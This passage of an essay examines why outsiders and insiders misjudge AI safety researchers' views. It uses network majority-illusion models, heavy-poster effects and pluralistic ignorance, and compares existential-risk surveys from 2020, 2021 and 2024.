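The discussion so far has assumed that the observer has had some chance to see the whole group. The model in *Stereotypes* goes further and assumes that the observer has the true distribution in memory and makes errors when recalling it. That is a strange assumption about someone who has never met an AI safety researcher and has only seen a few on television. Such a person's impression depends first on which researchers they come across.

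Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, studied a version of this problem in which people judge how common something is by looking at their friends. Their work builds on the "friendship paradox", which is that your friends have more friends than you do on average, because popular people are on many friend lists. If popular people also tend to share an opinion, many people will have friends who hold it.

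A network of eight people is enough to show the effect. Suppose A and B are well known, and the other six (C to H) are each friends with both of them. The six also form three pairs of friends (C–D, E–F and G–H), so A and B have six friends each and everyone else has three. Suppose also that exactly two of the eight people expect a catastrophe.

| Who expects a catastrophe | Seen by A and B | Seen by C and D | Seen by E, F, G and H |
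|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 of 6 friends | 2 of 3 friends | 2 of 3 friends |
| C and D | 2 of 6 friends | 1 of 3 friends | 0 of 3 friends |

In both rows, 25% of people hold the opinion. When the two well-known people hold it, all six others see it in most of their friends, but when C and D hold it, nobody does. Everyone in this network counts and remembers correctly.

Lerman and colleagues found that in simulated networks of 10,000 people with a few extremely popular members, between 60% and 80% of people could see a majority of their friends holding a trait that only 5% of the network had. The illusion was strongest when popular people were more likely to have the trait and were mostly linked to unpopular people.

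The effect was smaller in real networks but still considerable. Among political blogs, up to 60–70% had a majority of neighbours with a given trait when only 20% of all blogs had it. The effect was weaker among physicists who had written papers together, partly because well-connected physicists tended to work with one another. In both networks, the researchers assigned the traits themselves. AI safety researchers who share offices and write papers together may be more like the physicists, while people who follow them online may be more like the readers of the blogs.

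*Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) uses another well-known example, a karate club with 34 members. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would find that at least half their friends held it.

Social networks don't always produce majority illusions. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proved that if people's opinions are unrelated to how connected they are, the chance that most people are under a majority illusion shrinks to zero as the network grows. If opinions do depend on connections, the chance still goes to zero in a standard model where everyone is equally likely to know everyone else, but it can go to one in a model that allows for a few hugely popular people. So the fame of some researchers doesn't show that people misjudge the field. You would also need to know that the famous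 ones think differently from the rest.

### Heavy posters

Some people are visible mainly because they post a lot. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. The phrase "funhouse mirror" comes from a 2024 review by Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel. They argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and that this gives people false ideas of what others think (abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*).

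Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten of 100 researchers post 20 times a month and the other ninety post once. The ten write 200 of the 290 posts. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 think extinction is more likely than not, and that six of those 20 are among the heavy posters. Then the 20% of researchers with this view write 134 posts (6 × 20 + 14), or 46% of the total.

This is almost the same as the 45% in the earlier example, which came from a different mechanism. If a survey found that outsiders think nearly half of safety researchers expect extinction, you couldn't tell from that number whether they had read too many posts by the same ten people, overweighted what makes the field distinctive, or just guessed. You would need to know which it was to fix the mistake. Showing people a random sample of researchers would help if they had read too many posts by the same few people, but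 it might do little about overweighting, since people who saw all 25 cartoon girls still got the colours wrong.

Correct figures may help in either case. In experiments by Ahler and Sood, people who learned the true make-up of the opposing party came to see its supporters as less extreme.

### Silence and false consensus

Researchers who post once a month may have nothing to say, or they may think that nobody agrees with them. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't. This mistaken belief can sustain itself, because when people stay quiet, others who share their view don't hear from them and also conclude that they are alone.

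*(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* asked people how many sexual partners they wanted in future and what they thought the most common answer would be. About 40% of young men wanted just one partner, but none of them thought this was the most common answer.

In a second study, people estimated how many others would give each possible answer. They still underestimated how many would say one partner, but when the researchers averaged the estimates, one partner was the most common answer. So people had a somewhat better idea of the whole distribution than their guesses about the "typical" person suggested.

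People can also make the opposite mistake, called false consensus, and think that more people agree with them than really do. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* measured this in a study of what people mean by common words and politicians' names. Participants expected about two thirds of the others to share their answer, whether the true share was close to 0% or close to 80%.

It is hard to predict which error a given group will make. My best guess is that false consensus is more likely when people have never thought about whether others disagree, as with the meaning of ordinary words. Pluralistic ignorance requires misleading evidence, such as the reputation of young men or a loud minority. AI safety researchers have strong opinions and a public image that not all of them chose, so either error seems possible, and different people in the field could be making opposite errors at the same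 time.

The signers of the July 2026 petition who hoped the list would inform their colleagues seem to have been thinking of pluralistic ignorance. But such a list can also encourage false consensus, since the people who disagree aren't on it.

### The "ethics" and "alignment" caricatures

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter got over 30,000 signatures, but other researchers who worried about AI strongly criticized it because they thought it put speculative dangers ahead of harms that were already happening.

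In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe how this argument came to look like a fight between two camps. In the caricature they describe, "Ethics" people care about bias and inequality, think the problems are social and dismiss recent progress in AI as hype. "Alignment" people care about extinction, think the problems are technical and are motivated by effective altruism and longtermism (roughly, the view that we should give great weight to people in the distant future).

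The perceived divide between the alignment and ethics sides is partly real. Bristow and colleagues think one real difference is in how likely each side considers AI to get out of control. People on the alignment side generally expect that it will eventually be possible to build AI agents nobody can control, while people on the ethics side think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also come from different academic traditions and have somewhat different values.

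But both sides think that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, want strong regulation and support many of the same policies. The representativeness model offers a simple reason why the caricature leaves out these shared views. If nearly everyone on both sides wants regulation, then *p*/*q* is close to 1 and wanting regulation doesn't help tell the sides apart, whereas a belief in extinction does, even if many people on the alignment side don't put it first.

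The paper also argues that there are far more than two positions. People disagree about questions such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether open-source models are dangerous, and whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, and a person's answer to one doesn't always predict their answers to the others. This is persuasive, but Bristow and colleagues don't give the share of either side that holds each view, so we can't say how inaccurate the caricature is.

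### One viewpoint on the Alignment Forum

The other example is smaller and comes from inside the field. Around 2019, an alignment researcher reviewed roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work. He thought that all of them, apart from newsletters and a retrospective, came from one viewpoint, which he did not share.

He called it "viewpoint X" because its usual label, the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wasn't quite accurate. Its features included a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems, an interest in utility functions (mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants) and a preference for exact solutions over ones that can tolerate errors. He thought votes and comments also leaned towards this viewpoint. In his own series of posts, the chapter that gave his actual view got fewer votes than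 the earlier chapters, which he had written to persuade readers who held viewpoint X.

Viewpoint X was less common in alignment than this might suggest. The researcher knew plenty of people who saw things as he did, many of them at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but they talked in person and mostly didn't post on the forum. He said he was put off taking part mainly because so few people there shared his views.

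He knew others shared his view, so this was not pluralistic ignorance. It was closer to people leaving a forum that didn't offer what they wanted. Either way, an outsider who learned about alignment by reading the forum would have come away with a very uniform picture of it, and more so with each dissenter who left.

I wouldn't put much weight on the count. It covers about 20 posts, sorted by one person who had a stake in the answer. It is also seven years old, and the field has grown enormously since. Even at the time of the count, people disagreed about how uniform the field was. In another online discussion, a researcher objected to the claim that it was a monoculture, saying he had started working on AI safety despite knowing about the institute's approach and disliking it.

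### When the visible people are the moderate ones

All the examples so far have made a group look more extreme, or at least more uniform, than it is. In the network and social media examples, this happened only because the visible people held the unusual view. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 researchers think extinction is more likely than not, but none of the ten heavy posters do. Those 20 write 20 of the 290 posts, so a view held by 20% of researchers makes up 7% of what outsiders read.

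Television producers may prefer guests with alarming things to say, but governments and companies may prefer people who sound measured. A head of research at an AI company also has more reason to be careful in public than a student does. Jacob Coxon claims that executives tone down their fears in the press. If he is right, they sound less worried in public than they are.

On its own, the representativeness model only exaggerates true differences, so if safety researchers are more worried than AI researchers, it always makes them look even more worried than they are. A survey finding that outsiders underestimate how worried the safety field is would therefore count against representativeness as the main cause of their error. Bordalo and colleagues note that many studies of beliefs about race and gender have found them roughly accurate, and others have found that people underestimate real differences.

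The network models can produce either result, but they leave out who becomes visible and why, which matters most. They take the popular people and their opinions as given.

Exposure and memory could also combine to exaggerate how common a view seems. In the invented 30/50/20 split, suppose researchers who put the chance of extinction above 50% each get twice as much attention as the others. An observer who counted what they came across would think 33% of the field held this view. If the observer also overweighted distinctive views, with θ at 1, the perceived share would be 77%.

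Now suppose instead that these researchers get only 55% as much attention as the others. The same observer would correctly put their share at 20%, but would misjudge the rest of the field, thinking that only 11% of researchers put the chance of extinction below 10%, when 30% do.

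## Two early surveys of AI safety researchers that gave different answers

Two of the earliest surveys of AI safety researchers, from August 2020 and May 2021, had very different results. The median respondent put the risk from AI at 10% in the first and 30% in the second. Only nine months separate the surveys, so most of the gap probably comes from who answered and how the organisers asked. Both predate ChatGPT, and a more recent survey of AI safety leaders, from February 2026, had a median of 25%.

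### What the two surveys asked

As Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) explain in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they sent the 2020 survey to 135 researchers. Some worked independently and the rest worked at organisations including:

- research groups focused on AI safety, namely the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and AI Impacts
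- institutes that study catastrophic risks of many kinds, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal AI institute Mila, the Washington think tank CSET, the Partnership on AI, and the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

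The organisers asked how likely it is that an "existential catastrophe due to AI" will ever happen. They defined an existential catastrophe as the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". It counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. The published write-up leaves out the answers to this question, but one of the organisers gave them in a comment under the other survey's results. The mean was 23% and the median 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

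Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran the other survey and reported it in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). He sent two questions to about 117 people: MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and anyone who worked on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or Open Philanthropy. The figure is approximate, partly because a contact at OpenAI posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and guessed how many members qualified.

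Both of Bensinger's questions were about how likely the future is to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the second it was AI systems not doing what "the people deploying them wanted/intended". Respondents were asked in a note to answer the first question by comparing our future with one in which humanity had made a huge effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years. One reader commented on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* that the note completely changed how they understood the question. The second question is simpler and closer to the one from 2020.

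| | Clarke and colleagues | Bensinger, second question |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2020 | 3–26 May 2021 |
| Invited | 135 | About 117 |
| Answered | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse and war | Future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended |
| Form of answer | Choice from a list of percentages | Any number |
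| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| Median | 10% | 30% |

Bensinger also published the individual answers without names. On the second question they range from 2% to 98% and are spread much more evenly than those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Of the 43 people who gave a single number, 17 answered below 25% and 18 answered 50% or more, which leaves only 8 in between, where the median of 30% falls. The person who answered 2% still thought it about 94% likely that humans will build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most or all of the work people do).

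### How much of the gap comes from MIRI

An obvious possible explanation for the difference was the larger share of MIRI researchers in the 2021 survey. Bensinger broke the second question down by employer in a comment on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (Bensinger, 2021). The five respondents who named MIRI had a mean of 80%, and the 22 who named another employer had a mean of 27.8%. MIRI employees made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey.

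We can estimate what this difference did to the mean by keeping the two groups' answers fixed and changing only MIRI's share.

- With MIRI at 5 of 27, the mean is 0.185 × 80% + 0.815 × 27.8% ≈ 37.5%.
- With MIRI at 1 of 43, or about 2%, it is 0.023 × 80% + 0.977 × 27.8% ≈ 29%.

This takes 8.5 points off the mean, which is half of the 17-point gap between the surveys.

But the calculation leaves out everyone who didn't name an employer, and in Bensinger's survey these people were unusually worried. The 16 of them who gave a single number had a mean of about 45%. If none of the 16 worked at MIRI, giving MIRI a 2% share of the whole survey lowers the survey's mean only from 40% to 36%. If five did, they would account for the group's high mean, and the same adjustment would lower the survey's mean to 29%. So MIRI accounts for between 4 and 11 of the 17 points. Some of the 16 had probably just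 left OpenAI and had no obvious employer to name. The 2020 survey has a similar problem, because 32 of its 75 respondents gave no affiliation.

It isn't clear how much weight MIRI staff should get in the mean. They made up 15% of the people Bensinger invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they don't seem to have been much keener to answer than others. But his list covered only a few organisations. If the whole field had about 400 people, as the headcount quoted earlier estimated for 2022, the 17 MIRI researchers he invited were about 4% of it. Giving MIRI staff that weight would put the mean at roughly 30%, still counting only respondents who named an employer.

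The five MIRI respondents in Bensinger's survey can account for much of the difference in means, but almost none of the difference between the medians of 30% and 10%. Without them, the median answer to his second question would still be 30%. Among only those who named another employer, it was 26%.

Other differences between the two invitation lists may have affected the median more. In the published answers, the 26 people who said they did only technical safety research had a median of 35%, while the 10 who said they did only governance or strategy research had a median of 16.5%. The 2020 list included more policy groups, and more institutes for which AI was one risk among several. Bensinger made a similar point when he compared the lists, and noted that his own had more AI researchers. Ten people are too few to adjust the figures reliably, but the difference is consistent with the 2020 survey's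 lower median.

### Wording that should have made the gap smaller

The 2020 survey produced lower estimates even though its question was broader. The 2020 definition included misuse of AI and wars that AI makes worse, while Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that fail to do what the people deploying them intended. As the organiser who posted the 2020 figures pointed out, someone who answered both questions consistently should have given a higher number in 2020.

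In the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Three of the scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave these a combined 50%. The rest went to war, misuse and "other scenarios". If about half of the 23% risk came from AI with the wrong goals, the 2020 figure comparable to Bensinger's 40% is about 12%. This is approximate, because people who think the total risk is high may divide it differently, and because there were problems with treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive, as Schuett acknowledged in the discussion of the results.

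The scenario answers also show that the field had moved away from its best-known story, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world. The survey called this scenario "Superintelligence" after Nick Bostrom's book. It had received more scrutiny than any other scenario, but its median share was about the same as that of the other four, which were all between 10% and 12.5%. 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for it since they started working on AI safety or governance.

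However, people don't always take questions literally. "Drastically less than it could have been" sounds milder than "existential catastrophe", and some of Bensinger's respondents were unsure what it covered. One wondered whether it included a future far better than the present that could have been better still, and answered 20% as a compromise between that reading and a narrower one. Another answered 50% but thought the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Bensinger would count the loss of 10% of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases in which very little of that potential remains.

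The organiser thought some respondents might have misread the 2020 question too, taking "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition, which would have lowered their answers. If so, the difference in wording could have widened the gap between the surveys, although it should have narrowed it if people had read the questions as written. Nobody gave both versions to the same people, so we can't say by how much.

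### The list of answers and the person asking

Respondents in 2020 had to choose their answer from a list of 33 percentages, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers seem normal. The low numbers also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%, although he doubted that the order made much difference.

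His argument is plausible because the respondents were so unsure of their estimates. When Clarke and colleagues asked them how confident they were, on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6, the median answer was 2. Someone who could equally well say 5% or 20% may pick whichever looks more reasonable on the form. But we don't know how many would have given a higher number if they had been asked to write it in an empty box.

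Bensinger's survey had its own bias, which probably worked in the other direction. He was known to think the risk was high, and he had just been arguing about it on a public forum that some of his respondents read. He warned that this might have anchored their answers or made them want to please him. The answers were also confidential but not anonymous. Bensinger removed respondents' names before he published the data, so at least some of them knew he could see who they were.

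People who thought the risk was high may also have been more likely to reply. Bensinger noticed a small sign of this: respondents who gave high probabilities left many more substantive comments. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the group more worried than it was, just as the people who post most distort impressions of a field. But response rates were almost the same among people who got the survey early, in the middle and late, so there is no sign that the timing of the invitation affected his results.

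Nobody has measured how much each of these effects contributed to the gap. Only MIRI's share can be calculated, and the result depends on who the unaffiliated respondents were. The best guess is that the medians differ because of some mixture of a more technical group of respondents, the list of answers and the milder wording.

### Forecasts of the results

A few days before publishing the results, Bensinger posted the two questions and invited readers to guess the answers. Forecasts that six people gave under their usernames can be compared with the outcome.

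| | First question, mean | First question, median | Second question, mean | Second question, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | **30%** | **20%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| elifland | 23% | 15% | 33% | 25% |
| WilliamKiely | 18% | 10% | 45% | 30% |
| Ben Pace | 15% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| bsokolowsky | 69% | 64% | 40% | 37% |
| MichaelA | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| SamClarke | – | 5% | – | 5% |

Five of the six guessed too low on the first question, and most of them also guessed too low on the second. SamClarke guessed further below the results than anyone else, even though he was one of the organisers of the 2020 survey and had presumably seen its answers.

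MichaelA explained his reasoning on the prediction page. He expected MIRI staff to make up about a quarter of respondents and to give a mean of 40% on the first question, and everyone else to give a mean of 7%. He underestimated how worried both groups were. MIRI staff gave a mean of 70%, and people who named another employer gave a mean of about 19%. But MIRI staff made up a smaller share of respondents than he expected, which on its own would have made his forecast too high.

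Another reader made a forecast for each organisation. On the second question, they expected a mean of 60% for MIRI (the actual mean was 80%), 18% for the Berkeley center (39%), 15% for OpenAI (21%), 11% for the Future of Humanity Institute (27%) and 8% for Open Philanthropy (35%). The reader correctly predicted that MIRI would be the most worried but underestimated all five means, which they attributed to their own relative optimism.

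These forecasts are second-order beliefs, and they suggest that people close to the field underestimated how worried its researchers were. The representativeness model predicts that outsiders will make the opposite error. But a handful of volunteers is very little evidence, and they were predicting the answers of only the 44 people who replied. If Bensinger's survey attracted unusually worried people, a forecaster could have been wrong about the survey but right about the field. For example, a guess of 10% for the median would have been a poor forecast of his results, even though it matched the 2020 median exactly.

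### Were public estimates too low?

Bensinger ran his survey because of an argument about Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In April 2021, the report put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power at about 5%. Bensinger replied that people in the effective altruism movement had a record of "low-balling" the risk in public. One of his examples was the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 estimated the risk of a severe catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Another was a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which gives a minimum but not his best guess.

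Bensinger also repeated a claim he first made in 2017, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, offered to bet against it. Carlsmith thought it conflicted with what he had heard from researchers outside MIRI. He agreed that people might give low numbers to avoid looking alarmist, but pointed out that they might also give high ones to be on the safe side.

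Of the 19 relevant respondents, 11 (58%) answered above 10% on the first question. Bensinger reported that he had been wrong, and one reader praised him for saying so. But five of the other eight had answered exactly 10%. If his claim had been about researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, it would have been right, with a share of 16 out of 19, or 84%.

He later used the more inclusive threshold, which counts answers of exactly 10%. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (Bensinger, 2023), he wrote that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations gave "double-digit probabilities" in the 2021 survey. That figure is based on all respondents' answers to the second question, and it falls to 79% if only answers above 10% are counted. It describes only the people who replied, fewer than four in ten of those invited. None of them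 named DeepMind as their employer, although it was on the list. A commenter objected that citing such a figure without caveats was like using the views of philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, to show that most philosophers believe in God.

Although Bensinger's claim had failed, his respondents still gave higher numbers than most people had given in public. MichaelA kept a database of published estimates, and he ranked the survey's estimate about fourth highest out of roughly 15. It was higher than the estimates of Ord, Carlsmith and Paul Christiano, and lower than those of the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and the investor Jaan Tallinn. MichaelA found this odd, since most of the people in his database worked at the same organisations as the respondents.

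Readers proposed several explanations:

- People may shade their numbers down in public. Someone who calls a risk unlikely but serious sounds like a sober scientist, and someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank.
- The most worried people may give no number at all, because they fear starting a panic or don't want to spend days defending an unusual view. Bensinger thought that this was a large part of the answer.
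- With so few public estimates, chance matters. If the first person to publish a number happens to be an optimist, other optimists may feel freer to follow.

Public estimates would be too low if researchers understated their real estimates, or if those with higher estimates didn't publish them. You could detect the second problem only by asking people who have never published a number.

MichaelA had a good objection to both. If confidentiality brings out higher numbers, it should do so every time, but the three earlier anonymous surveys he knew of had all produced lower numbers than Bensinger's. These were a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, an earlier AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, and the 2020 survey. Another commenter answered that the conference was too long ago and that AI researchers were a different population, leaving only the 2020 survey as relevant counter-evidence.

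But the 2020 survey is strong evidence against the idea that the typical researcher was more worried in private than in public. Its respondents came from many of the same organisations, and its median of 10% was the same as the estimate Ord had published for the next hundred years. The database comparison is also weak because, as MichaelA acknowledged, many of the public estimates stopped at a particular year or covered only one kind of catastrophe, while Bensinger's questions had no time limit.

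The most direct evidence in the discussion was a commenter's account of his own behaviour. After two conversations with people he thought would be put off by high numbers, he noticed that he had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years. He had also taken part in a confidential 2020 survey of the same kind, apparently Clarke and colleagues'. He felt uneasy about answering 65% when he expected many respected colleagues to say 10%, but he gave his real number anyway.

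## The 2024 survey that asked alignment researchers to predict each other

The commenter who felt uneasy about answering 65% was guessing what his colleagues would say and had no way to check. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, asked about 125 alignment researchers what they believed and what they thought the rest of the field believed. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published that May, reports that the researchers predicted their colleagues' views well on some questions and badly on others.

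Respondents rated each statement twice on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statement began with "I think" the first time and "I think the community believes" later in the form.

The 2024 survey asked the same people, in one sitting and in nearly the same words, what they believed and what they thought the community believed. Most of the evidence so far compares different people who answered different questions at different times. If most respondents reject a statement but think the community accepts it, they are wrong about each other, whether or not the statement is true.

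The scale makes small errors hard to see. If everyone knew that the field was evenly split on a question, they might all choose the middle option to describe the community, while their own answers ran from one end of the scale to the other. The two sets of answers would look very different even though nobody had made a mistake. The guesses therefore count as errors only if they lean in the wrong direction, or much too far in the right one. AE Studio suggested that a future survey could let people predict the full spread of answers.

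### What they got wrong and what they got right

| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they thought the community believed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community generally expects it |
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" | About 70% disagreed | Safety and capabilities work are incompatible |
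| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | About 65% disagreed | Safety and capabilities work are incompatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |
| Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| Most promising research directions | Testing models and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |

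AE Studio published charts for the AGI question but gave no percentages in the text and did not define AGI. Respondents made a similar mistake about superintelligence within five years. Part of the error may come from the word "expect". Someone who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by early 2029 would probably disagree with the statement. If everyone in the field said 40%, nobody would expect AGI by then, but someone listening to them could easily think they did.

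Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable rather than safer. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a later essay by the company, reports the percentages for the two statements about it. Both statements are extreme, because almost any useful alignment research could make AI more capable. It is therefore not very surprising that most respondents disagreed, but more surprising that they thought the community would agree. Two respondents found the wording unclear, which may have added some noise.

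The 125 respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were. But they also generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment in time, and that it left many plausible approaches unexplored. These views are compatible, because significant progress may still fall short of a solution. Reporting only one of these results could make the respondents seem more optimistic or more pessimistic than they were.

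Respondents also overestimated how much their colleagues value high intelligence, and underestimated how much they value working hard and getting on with people. The error was larger, a factor of about 2.5, in AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), a version for the company's website, gives the same factor for the alignment researchers, although the original write-up says the error was larger among effective altruists.

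Respondents predicted each other's views most accurately on research directions. They were keenest on testing models and on interpretability, followed by attempts to control today's models, for example by removing deception. They were less keen on getting AI to solve alignment for us, and least keen on theory. Their predictions of the community's preferences followed the same order. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reported that its summer 2024 applicants and mentors had similar priorities, so this ranking probably doesn't depend much on who answered the survey.

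### Support for a pause

More than 60% of respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A reader objected that the statement covers two things, since someone could want a slowdown but not a pause. Cameron Berg, who led the project, replied that the aim was to learn whether researchers considered the current pace acceptable. The answers show that most respondents did not, but they don't show how many wanted AI development to stop. People had the same trouble in 2026 when they argued about what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted.

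Another reader used the public data to split the answers by experience. Support was about 55% among respondents who had published an alignment paper and about 75% among those who had not. Since total support was somewhere above 60%, roughly half the sample must have published, which puts about 60 people in each group. Chance alone would seldom produce a 20-point gap between groups of that size, so a survey of established researchers would probably have found a smaller majority.

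AE Studio's write-up gives no predictions for this statement, so we can't tell from it whether people who wanted a slowdown in 2024 thought they were in the minority.

### Do the errors run towards the loudest voices?

Respondents thought alignment researchers were more inclined to expect AGI soon, more suspicious of work that might speed up AI, and more pessimistic than they actually were. Someone who knew the field mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky and its other famous pessimists would probably have made the same mistakes. In written comments, some respondents complained that a few thought leaders had too much influence. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these comments, so it isn't clear how many people made the complaint.

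But nobody measured how much attention each view was getting in 2024, and the errors could also have another explanation. Short timelines, pessimism and suspicion of capabilities research all distinguish alignment researchers from other AI researchers. The representativeness model predicts that people will overestimate how common such views are, even if they hear from everyone equally. It also fits the error about intelligence, because intelligence is part of the field's stereotype.

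Loudness doesn't explain as easily why respondents guessed well about their colleagues' views on research directions. Yudkowsky's institute was best known for theory, and theory had dominated the Alignment Forum five years earlier, yet respondents knew that their colleagues didn't find it very promising. One likely reason is that researchers can see which papers their colleagues write and which projects they join, but may never hear when those colleagues expect AGI.

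Funding may also have influenced the guesses. In the parallel survey, effective altruists overestimated how keen others in the movement were on reducing risks from AI. AE Studio noticed that these guesses matched what the largest funders were paying for. If alignment researchers also judge their field by its funding, their guesses about research directions could be right simply because funders and researchers like the same ones.

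Most of the volunteers who predicted the results of an earlier survey, Bensinger's from 2021, erred in the opposite direction and guessed too low. One of them put the risk at about 4% himself in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*. He knew that he was less worried than most and forecast a higher mean, but the actual mean was more than twice his forecast.

### False consensus or pluralistic ignorance?

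AE Studio designed the paired questions to look for "false-consensus-effect-style results" and called its findings that. But on AGI and capabilities research, most respondents held one view and thought the community held the opposite, a pattern called pluralistic ignorance.

The two errors can occur together, though. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years. These 30 guess that 75% of the field agrees with them, while the other 70 guess that 55% of the field expects AGI that soon. The average guess is

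0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 55% = 61%

which is about twice the true share. The 70 who don't expect AGI soon think they are in the minority, as in pluralistic ignorance. The 30 who do expect it give the highest guess, as in false consensus. To find out whether this happened, you would have to compare the guesses of people who held each view. AE Studio's write-up compares only the totals, but the company published the anonymised answers, so anyone could do it.

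A simpler explanation is that respondents gave middling answers when they were unsure. That could account for the guesses about multidisciplinary work, where the true figure was not much above half. It can't easily account for the errors about AGI and capabilities research, where the guesses fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the true figures.

"Pluralistic ignorance" may still be too strong a term, because AE Studio didn't ask whether respondents had kept quiet about their views. People with longer timelines might have said so openly but attracted less attention.

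The mistake could matter in either case. A researcher who wrongly thinks colleagues expect AGI within five years may drop a ten-year project because asking them for support seems hopeless.

### Who answered

On 3 February 2024, *Survey for alignment researchers* (Berg, 2024) invited people to take part in the survey. AE Studio recruited almost all participants through posts on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety researchers write, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. When a reader asked who counted as an alignment researcher, AE Studio encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take the survey.

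More than half of the respondents were under 30, and 84% were men. About 75% had spent more than one year in alignment, but only about 40% had spent two years or more. About 80% had some kind of funding for their work, and 18%, or about 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

Respondents who named their employer came from 24 organisations. These included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Many of the 24 are small groups or training programmes. An organisation needed only one respondent to be listed, so the list doesn't show how many respondents worked at the large companies.

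For each respondent who was grant-funded at the time, AE Studio gave $40 to a charity the respondent chose. It made 93 of these donations before stopping in March, and 37 went to AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers try out research and was short of money. One respondent had seen the survey in the camp's chat group and filled it in largely for the donation, though he wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp.

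Another reader gave up halfway because the form was long and full of compulsory personality questions. He suspected it would mostly attract junior people with time to spare, and that the "leaders" would be running very small organisations. AE Studio replied that $40 for 15 minutes was equivalent to a salary of about $330,000 a year. That rate is a good reason to think the survey was worth people's time, but it doesn't show that busy people took it.

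The make-up of the sample matters for the guesses as well as for the opinions. Respondents were guessing about the community as a whole, and AE Studio could check those guesses only against the people who had answered. Write *g* for the average guess, *a* for the true figure among respondents and *f* for the true figure in the whole field. Then

*g* − *a* = (*g* − *f*) + (*f* − *a*)

The first bracket is the error in people's guesses about the field, and the second is the difference between the field and the sample. In the example above, *g* is 61% and *a* is 30%, a gap of 31 points. If half of the field expected AGI within five years, 11 of those points would be misperception and the other 20 would come from an unrepresentative sample.

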